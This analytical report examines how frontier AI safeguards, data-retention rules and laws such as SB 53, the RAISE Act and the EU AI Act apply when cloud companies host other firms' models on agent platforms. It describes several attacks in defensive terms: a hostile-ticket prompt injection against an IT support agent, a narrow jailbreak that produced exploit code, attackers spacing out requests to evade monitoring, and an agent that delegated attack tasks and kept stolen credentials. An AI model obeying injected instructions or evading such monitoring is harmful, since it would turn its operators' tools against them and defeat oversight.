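Google's contract terms bind customers who build agents on Vertex AI. The Gemini 3.5 Flash model card states that Google Cloud's terms of service apply on the agent platform, while separate terms apply in Google AI Studio, a tool for developers. Customers of Google Cloud's generative AI services must also follow the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which bans illegal activity, attacks on other people's systems and attempts to get round safety filters. Since December 2024, the policy has also banned automated decisions that seriously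 harm people's rights in areas such as employment or healthcare, unless a person supervises them.

That last ban has the same gap as Amazon's rules on consequential decisions, so it probably wouldn't apply to the IT support agent. Google's acceptable use policy, like Amazon's, does little about an outsider who hijacks an honest customer's agent. If the firm switches to Claude, it must also accept Anthropic's rules for using the model.

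The remaining protections are tools that customers configure. Gemini has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, and some protections that customers can't turn off, such as those against child sexual abuse material. The adjustable filters check the content of text, so they may not flag a polite request to run a script on every laptop. Model Armor, a separate Google Cloud service, screens a model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection, jailbreaks and sensitive data. It also works with other developers' models.

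The firm's most dependable protection against the hostile ticket would again be ordinary code. Google's Agent Development Kit lets developers run a check before each tool call, so the firm could apply the same rule as on AgentCore and allow scripts only on the laptop of the employee who filed the ticket. It would again have to block other routes to the laptops, and also prevent anyone from filing a ticket in a colleague's name.

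## Whose safeguards apply when another company's model runs on the platform?

When a platform hosts another company's closed model, the model's maker provides most of the safeguards against severe misuse, although the cloud company may operate some of them. For example, Anthropic's rules for its most capable Claude models apply on Bedrock, Google's agent platform and Foundry, even though the hosts' frameworks don't require them to test Claude. The maker of an open-weight model has no comparable control, because the host runs its own copy.

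### What comes with a Covered Model

Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines covered models as Claude models whose abilities, for example in cybersecurity or agentic work, substantially exceed those of earlier generations and create more risk if misused. It lists six: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the matching versions of Claude Mythos. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

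Anthropic writes that "these policies follow the model," including onto third-party clouds. The extra rules therefore apply on any of the three hosts if the firm moves its IT support agent to Fable 5.2, but not if it chooses Claude Opus 4.8, which isn't on the list. Some of the safeguards depend on the host more than others.

| Safeguard | How it works | Who has to act on another company's cloud |
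|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines dangerous requests | Nobody, because the behaviour is in the weights |
| Classifiers | Smaller AI systems block dangerous requests and answers as they occur | Whoever runs the model |
| Retention and monitoring | Automated systems search 30 days of traffic for patterns of misuse | Whoever holds the traffic |
| Usage policy | Anthropic bans certain uses | The customer must comply; Anthropic or the host can cut off access |
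| Limited access | Only approved partners can use Mythos | Anthropic approves partners; the host keeps others out |

The classifiers can change how an agent behaves. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that this safety margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. A chatbot user might just get a weaker answer, but in an agent, Opus 4.8 may take over halfway through a task with the same tools and permissions. A firm testing its IT support agent on Fable 5 therefore needs to test it on Opus 4.8 as well.

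Classifiers work during a single interaction, so they can miss an attack spread over many interactions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a larger operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Many requests in such an operation could look like ordinary administration when viewed individually. Anthropic therefore requires prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days so that automated systems can compare them.

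### The first version on Bedrock

When Claude Fable 5 launched on Amazon Bedrock on 9 June 2026, customers could use it only after choosing a retention mode called "provider_data_share", which allowed Bedrock to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review. Near the end of its launch post, AWS warned that the data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". For every earlier Bedrock model, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), prompts and outputs stayed inside AWS and the model's maker never saw them.

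Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that AWS had destroyed the main reason for using Bedrock, that it was a neutral broker between customers and model makers. Regulated firms would now have to treat Anthropic as another company with access to their data, revise their contracts and repeat their legal reviews. European firms also had to consider that US authorities could demand the data from Anthropic. For the IT support agent, the data would include every ticket and whatever employees had typed into it.

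Farris also objected to the launch. Anyone with a suitable key could turn on sharing for a whole account with one instruction, and AWS gave security teams no warning. Organisations could use an AWS rule to block such changes, but AWS didn't publish the guidance until after the launch. AWS logged the change under a different source from ordinary Bedrock activity, so existing monitoring tools could miss it.

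Anthropic replied that it needed the data to detect misuse and wouldn't train models on it. By default, none of its staff could read the retained conversations. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a tamper-proof log would record each time they did. These assurances address the concern that customers' prompts would be used to train a future Claude, but they don't resolve Farris's main objection, because Bedrock customers had chosen the service partly so that no model maker could see their data at all.

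Anthropic and AWS also gave different accounts of where the data went. Anthropic's guidance on Covered Models says that Bedrock's retained data is kept inside AWS, whereas AWS's launch post said that it left. In a shorter June notice, AWS (2026) contradicted the launch post, writing that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure". Farris suggested that the data might be stored on AWS while Anthropic's systems and reviewers read it there. That would reconcile the statements, but a compliance officer could not have confirmed it from them.

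### AWS takes over the review

By the launch of Fable 5.1 at the start of September, AWS had replaced the sharing requirement with a mode called "aws_review", in which Amazon's staff do any human review. AWS's newer *Data retention* guidance extends this arrangement to Fable 5.2.

| Bedrock mode | What happens to prompts and outputs |
|---|---|
| none | AWS keeps nothing and shares nothing |
| default | The model's own retention policy applies; the model maker receives nothing |
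| aws_review | AWS may keep the data and have its staff review it, if the model requires this |
| provider_data_share (old) | The same as aws_review, because Bedrock doesn't currently share data with model makers |

The customer's mode limits what AWS may do, and each model requires a minimum mode. For all three Fable models, that minimum is "aws_review". If the firm has set its account to "none", Bedrock returns an error when its IT support agent calls Fable. The firm can switch to "aws_review" without affecting an agent that runs on Opus 4.8, because AWS doesn't keep that model's traffic in any mode. AWS describes its no-sharing rule as how Bedrock works "today", which leaves open whether it shared anything with Anthropic in June.

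For Fable, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated abuse detection on it, and AWS staff may read any flagged content. Anthropic still sets the condition, but AWS now applies it and judges the flagged cases. This largely answers the complaint about data leaving AWS, although it weakens detection somewhat. Anthropic justified retention by arguing that misuse can spread across sessions and accounts. If an attacker divides the work between Bedrock and Google's platform, each cloud company sees only the activity on its own platform unless they share what they find.

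### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Banks, hospitals and other regulated customers did not want to leave their prompts with either company. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, proposed storing the data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. AWS (2026) helped build the system. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could start using this storage option.

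Suppose the firm with the IT support agent is eligible and runs Fable on Bedrock. The agent's prompts and outputs go into storage that the firm controls. An automated system scans a rolling window of them for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents acting beyond their users' intentions. If it finds something, it sends the firm's security team a Safety Case to investigate, which is a report that contains no prompts or responses. On Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company operates this system, and neither its staff nor Anthropic's can read the conversations.

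This suits an honest customer with a good security team. If an attacker steals the agent's credentials and uses them for a week, the monitoring might detect a pattern that no single request would show. But the alerts go to the customer, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now find people to handle them. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window, so outsiders can't tell whether an attacker could avoid detection by spacing out requests.

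The design helps protect a customer from intruders and faulty agents, but it gives other people less protection from a customer that is itself the attacker, because the alert would go to that customer. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting the scheme to eligible organisations. The trained refusals and real-time classifiers also remain in place, and none of the new options changes how the model behaves.

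Anthropic has also accepted a temporary gap in monitoring. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, so nobody stores their prompts or outputs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows this on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. The real-time classifiers still apply to these customers, but the monitoring over time that Anthropic called necessary when it introduced the retention rule does not. The risk may be small, since the arrangement covers large, known organisations using the model for internal work, and Anthropic can withdraw it. But stolen credentials from these organisations would be valuable to an attacker.

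AWS has also taken over more of the administration of exemptions from data retention, though the model maker still has a say in who gets one. In an earlier version of its guidance, AWS wrote that Anthropic managed decisions about zero retention for Claude. Customers now apply through AWS, which assesses each account and model "in coordination with the model provider".

### Google Cloud, Foundry and OpenAI's models

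The same Claude model comes with different operating arrangements on each cloud.

| Model and route | Who runs the monitoring | Traffic kept under the standard rules | Customer-held storage in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable on Bedrock | AWS | All of it, inside AWS | Public beta |
| Fable on Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | All of it, under Anthropic's control | Public beta |
| Fable on Google's agent platform | Google, under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | All of it, inside Google Cloud | Public beta |
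| Fable on Foundry | Anthropic | All of it; flagged content can leave Azure | Planned |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS | Only what classifiers flag, inside AWS | Not part of Anthropic's scheme |

Google's arrangement is similar to Amazon's. A customer must turn on data retention before using a Covered Model, and the data stays in Google Cloud.

Microsoft plays a smaller part. Anthropic states that it "operates the inference", meaning that it runs the model, and that it is the data processor (*Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, from Anthropic). Customers can choose between a version hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and one hosted by Anthropic (*Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, from Anthropic). InfoQ (2026) reported in July that even with the Azure version, automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's Trust and Safety staff. One practitioner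 said on Reddit that a large Dutch bank had barred Claude on Foundry for this reason.

Microsoft also refers customers to Anthropic to learn how Anthropic stores Claude traffic and screens it for harmful content. In its launch post for Fable 5, Microsoft attributed the limits on cyber, biology and chemistry requests to Anthropic and promoted Foundry's guardrails as an addition to them. The post does not describe any test by Microsoft of Fable 5 inside Foundry's harness. Of the three companies' platforms, Foundry gives the model maker the clearest control over a hosted model.

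On 10 June, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* relayed a report that Microsoft was restricting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention rule. Microsoft was selling the model to Foundry customers at the time.

For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. Eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing. This rule exposes less customer data than the Fable rule, but it can miss an attack made up of requests that each look harmless, because AWS doesn't store requests that the classifiers pass. OpenAI has since moved in a similar direction to Anthropic. The Stack reported that OpenAI introduced a policy in August that lets customers store monitoring data on their own infrastructure.

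### When an agent builder sits in between

The safeguards attached to a model don't depend much on which tool a customer used to build the agent. Every request still has to reach the model, so the classifiers can check it. They can also check more than the user's original question, because each prompt includes the record of the task so far.

Who retains the data, and under which rules, depends on the service through which the agent calls the model. If the firm's IT support agent, built on AgentCore, calls Fable through Bedrock, AWS holds the data and reviews it under the Bedrock rules. If it calls Fable through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, Anthropic holds the data under its own controls, even if the agent's tools and instructions are identical. Under Anthropic's guidance for Claude Code, its coding agent, the cloud's retention setting likewise applies when the agent uses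 a customer's Bedrock or Google Cloud credentials.

On Foundry, the customer sets data retention for a whole Azure subscription, so a company with a zero-retention subscription has to create a separate one for its Fable agents. Microsoft offered Fable 5 through Foundry Agent Service at launch, so Fable agents built there come under Anthropic's rules.

It is less clear which safeguards apply in Copilot Studio. Anthropic applies its policies on "every surface" where it offers a Covered Model, which would include Copilot Studio if Microsoft made one available there. But Anthropic's list of places to get Fable 5.2 includes Foundry and not Copilot Studio. Anthropic also lets the owners of some products built on Claude offer zero retention to their business customers, on terms it agrees with each owner. A Copilot Studio customer can therefore expect the model's trained refusals and classifiers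 to work as usual, but can't assume that Foundry's retention settings apply. The customer would need Microsoft to confirm which Claude model the agent uses and who keeps the prompts.

None of these safeguards checks the agent's permissions, so they offer limited protection against the hostile ticket. A classifier built to catch hacking may treat each request to run an approved script as routine maintenance. Monitoring over time is more likely to detect the sudden burst of activity, but many of the laptops may already have run the script by then.

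### How Fable 5 disappeared from three clouds

In June 2026, a dispute tested who controls a hosted model when something goes wrong. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and all three cloud companies sold it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

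Amazon researchers then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. AWS removed them from Bedrock at Anthropic's request, and customers of Google Cloud and Foundry also lost access. Older Claude models were unaffected. A firm that had moved its IT support agent to Fable 5 that week would have had to switch models on a Friday evening and repeat its tests.

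Anthropic complied but argued that the government had overreacted. It tested at least eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that every one could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company said that applying the order's standard across the industry would essentially stop all new frontier releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its comparison is still relevant evidence, because a jailbreak matters less if other models already do the same things without one. The government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders can't properly weigh its case against Anthropic's.

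Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models, tried both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged them extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day and to the cloud platforms after that.

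In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS security chief Amy Herzog wrote that AWS's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve the protections further. She concluded that the new version offered much stronger reasoning "without giving adversaries significant new security capabilities", but AWS published no test results to support this. Still, the post shows that a host examined another company's frontier model for a severe risk and helped to strengthen its protections.

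The government could order the model's withdrawal, Anthropic decided how to comply, and AWS carried out the decision on its platform. Amazon was able to find a weakness that Anthropic's testers had missed or had not thought serious, but its frontier framework doesn't require it to examine the next Claude model in the same way. The dispute was also entirely about what the model would do on request, and the announcements describe no test of Fable 5 with AgentCore's memory, browser or command line.

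The episode did lead to a more regular role for the hosts. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The proposal scores each one on four matters:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

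By Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first of these, because other models offered the same help. A jailbreak that criminals were already using to cause a devastating power grid failure would fall into the most severe class. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary fixes for such a case as soon as it had confirmed the severity. If the companies adopt the scheme, a host that finds a flaw will have an agreed way to describe it to the model's maker and the government. The draft covers flaws in a model's safeguards but doesn't provide for a review of each new model before a host lists it.

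### An earlier attempt at joint review

Microsoft and OpenAI had already set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to examine new OpenAI models for major risks before public release. This gave Microsoft, as the host, a formal role in deciding whether another company's model was ready.

Microsoft, the host, had agreed to a joint check, but The New York Times reported in June 2024 that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval. Microsoft initially denied this, then confirmed that the tests had used the model and said the board had approved them afterwards.

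It is uncertain whether the board still reviews models. Microsoft's 2025 statement about reviewing OpenAI's flagship models suggests that Microsoft continued some form of review, but doesn't identify the board as the reviewer. A joint board with OpenAI would also have no obvious authority over Claude, which Microsoft now offers on the same platform.

### Open-weight models

As with Amazon's Ergo, the maker of an open-weight model loses most of these controls once it publishes the weights. It has no traffic to monitor and can't switch off a copy that someone else is running. It can set conditions in a licence, but it can enforce them only after it learns of a violation.

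On Bedrock, AWS keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models for abuse detection, but exempts four open-weight OpenAI models (gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and two related safety models). If a company ran two IT support agents in the same AWS account, one on a closed OpenAI model and the other on gpt-oss-120b, AWS would store flagged requests only from the first.

AWS's usage policies still apply to the exempted models. Bedrock may use automated systems to detect breaches of those policies or of a model maker's terms, but AWS decides how thoroughly to check.

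Microsoft's catalogue works similarly for the models Microsoft hosts and manages itself. Microsoft says that it is the data processor for these models and that each model's licence governs how customers may use it. For Claude, by contrast, Anthropic runs the model and processes the data. A developer that only supplied the weights doesn't receive customers' prompts, so it can't check them for misuse.

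Microsoft acknowledges that someone could hide malware in a model. It treats a hosted model like any other software running in a virtual machine, so that a malicious model can't easily attack the rest of its cloud. It also scans the most prominent models in its catalogue for malware, software vulnerabilities and tampering. These precautions protect Microsoft and its customers from the model, but they don't measure how much the model could help a customer attack someone else.

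None of the three frontier frameworks requires such a test, so a customer can't assume that anyone has tested a model for severe risks just because it is in the catalogue. Testing every model in a catalogue as large as Foundry's would be impractical, but a host could reasonably start with the few whose general abilities approach the frontier.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere, so it is hard to expect a cloud company to contain one. There is still a case for testing the model at this point, because the host adds computing power, a ready-made harness and tools that many attackers would struggle to assemble. If the model proves dangerous, the host can also remove it from the catalogue and stop the agents that depend on it, which the model's maker cannot do.

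## Do frontier AI laws require cloud companies to cover their agent platforms?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act don't require a cloud company to test its agent platform for severe risks. All three laws place their main duties on the company that trained the model, so a cloud company may have duties for its own largest models but generally has none for other companies' models. EU rules come closest to covering platforms, because under them a model's developer should consider the tools and software that people will probably combine with the model.

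### California's tests for a frontier developer

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. It is a large frontier developer, with more duties, if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

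Microsoft, Amazon and Google easily pass the revenue test, so whether the act applies to them depends on the compute test. By the rough estimates given earlier, MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Base-2 fall well short of the compute threshold, so neither would make Microsoft a frontier developer in California, however many agents ran on them. Microsoft would become one as soon as it began training a model large enough to pass the compute test.

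A large frontier developer must publish a framework for its own frontier models and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company:

- sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and tests models against them;
- applies safeguards, and reviews them before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased model weights;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
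- manages the risks of using its own models internally, including models that get round oversight;
- follows recognised standards, governs the process and keeps the framework up to date.

The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

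California sets no minimum standard for any of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and notes that it prescribes no particular standards. Google could therefore comply without ever testing Gemini on Agent Runtime, as long as it described its approach honestly in its framework and followed it.

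The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from agents. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, when a frontier model has given expert-level help with a weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An agent can carry out an attack by itself much more easily than a chatbot can. The definition excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" only if the model didn't materially contribute, so a developer that ignored foreseeable uses of its model in agents would leave out part of the risk.

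The threshold is very high, though. To meet it through property damage alone, the IT support agent acting on the hostile ticket would have to cause an average of $500,000 in damage to each of the firm's two thousand laptops.

### Whether hosting or fine-tuning counts

SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". That fits well with what AWS does when it offers Claude on Bedrock. But deploying a model creates duties only for frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a frontier model. A cloud company that had never trained one could host every frontier model on the market without having any duties under SB 53.

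The wording is less clear for a host that has also trained a frontier model. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model", and the clause doesn't limit this to the developer's own models. If Google has trained a Gemini model above the threshold, then read literally, the clause would require Google to publish a report each time it added another company's frontier model to Model Garden.

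I doubt a court would accept that reading, and the rest of the section counts against it.

The required framework covers only the developer's own models, and the transparency report must summarise assessments made under that framework. The model's maker will normally have published its own report.

Fine-tuning counts towards a model's total computing power, but it probably doesn't make the host a frontier developer. Suppose a cloud company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune an open-weight model that another developer trained with 2 × 10²⁶. The result is a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. The cloud company is probably not a frontier developer, because that definition depends on the computing power "the person has used", and its own share is below 10²⁶. Microsoft's own one-third rule would still cover the model if Microsoft did the fine-tuning.

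Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. Among the changes listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they dropped models below the compute threshold, removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The first change matters most for agents, because it can leave out cyber models trained with little compute, like Microsoft's. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

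### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it closely follows California's act. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its requirements do not yet apply in December 2026.

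The amended text from the New York State Senate uses the same compute tests, revenue tests and definition of "deploy" as SB 53, so it treats hosting another company's model the same way. New York is stricter on some details. A large frontier developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each matter in its framework, and a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

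One New York provision comes closer to covering cloud hosts. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The act doesn't define "operate", and AWS arguably operates Claude when it runs the model on its own servers. The penalty clause refers more broadly to "any person" who does these things without a current filing.

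Even so, only large frontier developers have to file, and the filing contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details. On the broadest reading, New York would get these details from AWS but learn nothing about whether AgentCore is safe. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can make rules and may consider further reporting requirements.

The act also lets a large frontier developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. If a Claude agent on AgentCore caused a catastrophe, Anthropic could blame AWS's tools or the permissions the customer gave the agent. The act would not have required AWS to test those tools with Claude.

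### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A downstream provider builds its own or another company's model into an AI system. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The firm with the IT support agent is probably both a downstream provider and a deployer, because it assembled the agent and also uses it.

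The EU AI Act's duties that most resemble a frontier framework apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Because the EU threshold is a tenth of the one in the two American state laws, MAI-Base-2 would probably be covered by the EU's rules but not by either state's.

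Hosting another developer's model doesn't by itself make a company the model's provider. In an example from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider. The AI Act also defines distributors, which pass on other companies' products, but the definition covers AI systems and not models. AWS is therefore neither a provider nor a distributor when it offers Claude as a standalone model under Anthropic's name.

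A host can become a provider by retraining the model, but not by adding tools to an agent. The guidelines suggest treating a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one once the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Microsoft uses the same threshold for fine-tuning.

The platform itself could still count as an AI system. Copilot Studio combines models, tools and an interface, so Microsoft may well be the provider of a general-purpose AI system. Providers of such systems have few duties related to severe risks, because most of the act's requirements for systems apply only to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A customer who uses a general-purpose system for one of these purposes becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The company that supplied the tools must then agree in writing to give the customer the information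 and technical access needed to comply.

That supplier clause fits a cloud company's position better than anything else in the three laws, but it supports rules on matters like fair hiring, not biological weapons. It also won't apply for some time, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The IT support agent probably isn't high-risk. The firm's main duty under the act is to make sure employees know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

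### What the Code of Practice adds for agents

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to providers of systemic-risk models and expressly excludes AI systems, so it too appears to cover only models.

In practice, the chapter extends beyond the model itself. Signatories accept that a risk assessment should consider the system around the model, the other software it may work with and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The chapter lists access to tools and the level of human oversight as sources of risk. Testers should also give the model scaffolding and tools that match its expected use.

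If a platform changes after a model's release, a signatory may have to update its safety report on the model. It must do so if it has reason to think that the change has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks, and the chapter's examples of such changes include access to additional tools and new integrations into AI systems. A signatory that builds its own model into its own systems must also monitor the model there.

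If Google added a much better command-line tool to its managed agent service, its own framework would not call for a check, because there would be no new version of Gemini. The code would require Google to consider whether the tool undermines its existing safety case for Gemini and, if so, to reassess the model. This requirement comes closer than any of the other rules to covering agent platforms. But Google would still make the judgement itself, and the full report would go to the EU's AI Office, so outsiders may never learn what Google decided.

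Google has no equivalent duty for Claude on the same service. Anthropic has also signed the code and should consider the tools that customers will foreseeably give Claude. But Anthropic may learn about Google's new tool only when Google announces it, and it can't inspect the tool's inner workings.

### The IT support agent under the three laws

Suppose the firm operates in California, New York and the EU and builds its agent on Google's platform, first with Gemini and then with Claude. Suppose also that both models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, although a developer that trains efficiently can match the most capable models with fewer.

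| Law | Agent on Gemini | Agent on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Google publishes and follows a framework, summarises its tests of Gemini and reports critical incidents | Anthropic does this for Claude; Google probably owes nothing for it |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Google has similar duties, reports incidents faster and files a disclosure statement | Anthropic has these duties for Claude; Google still files because of its own models |
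| EU AI Act and code | Google assesses Gemini, including its foreseeable use in agents, and monitors it in Google's own systems | Anthropic assesses Claude, including its foreseeable use in agents; Google has no model duties unless it heavily retrains Claude |
| The firm's own duties | None under the state acts; in the EU, it tells staff that they are dealing with AI | The same |

Nobody in either column has to test the finished agent against a hostile ticket. The first two rows depend entirely on the training compute figure. If training Gemini had taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations, only the EU's rules would require Google to assess it for severe risks. If the firm used MAI-Thinking-1 on Foundry, and that model's true total is below 10²⁵, possibly none of the three laws would require anyone to assess it for those risks.

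### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that neither company signed it.

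*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as calling for four layers of checks at companies "training and deploying frontier models". These are internal controls on the models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways, a risk that arises mainly when a model has tools.

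On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines. By 31 December, each of the six companies is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

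The accord covers hosting marginally at best. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the signatories as writing that every company is responsible for developing "its own technology" safely. Google's agent platform is its own technology, so an auditor could reasonably ask how the controls on Gemini work there, but none of the four layers calls for Google to audit Claude.

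Under the accord, a customer who builds an agent on Bedrock with Claude gets a model whose maker has promised to hire an outside auditor, but a customer who chooses Amazon's own Ergo doesn't, even though Amazon made both the model and the platform. Customers choosing between Claude and the MAI models on Microsoft's Foundry face the same difference. Under the frontier frameworks, by contrast, choosing the host's own model usually brings more commitments from the host.

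### Whether the laws kept the frameworks narrow

Critics can argue that these laws gave companies a reason to keep agent platforms out of their frameworks. California and New York can fine a large frontier developer for breaking its own framework, and both prohibit misleading statements about compliance. If Google promised in its framework to test every new agent tool for severe risks, it could be fined for skipping testing that neither statute requires. A cautious lawyer would advise Google to limit the framework to the models the law covers and make any other promises elsewhere.

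The best evidence for this is Microsoft's February 2026 revision of its framework, which tied the framework's scope to these laws and removed the clause that covered any model Microsoft expected to have frontier capabilities.

However, the laws don't explain why the companies' frameworks started with models. Google published its first framework in 2024 and Amazon published its own in February 2025, both before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and both were already about models. According to the act's findings, major developers had made such frameworks an industry practice, so legislators largely adopted a form that the companies had chosen. The maximum fine of $1 million is also tiny for companies of this size, although a public finding that one had misled people about safety would hurt more. The laws may still help explain why the frameworks stayed narrow and why Microsoft's lost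 a useful clause.

Placing the duties on developers also makes sense because they are best able to test a model. Anthropic can switch off Claude's safeguards, fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities and study versions from different stages of training. A host usually can't, and on Foundry, Anthropic runs Claude itself. Requiring three cloud companies to each run a weapons study as large as the one for Nova 2.0 Lite on the same Claude model would be expensive and would probably reveal little that Anthropic couldn't have found.

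That reasoning is convincing for weapons, where the danger comes mostly from knowledge contained in the model. For agent tools, the same reasoning would make the host responsible. Only AWS can test an unreleased AgentCore feature or change it before launch, and Amazon's researchers showed in June that a host can find weaknesses in another company's model. If the law assigned each duty to the company best able to carry it out, Anthropic would still run the weapons tests, and AWS would test what its harness adds to the frontier models it offers.

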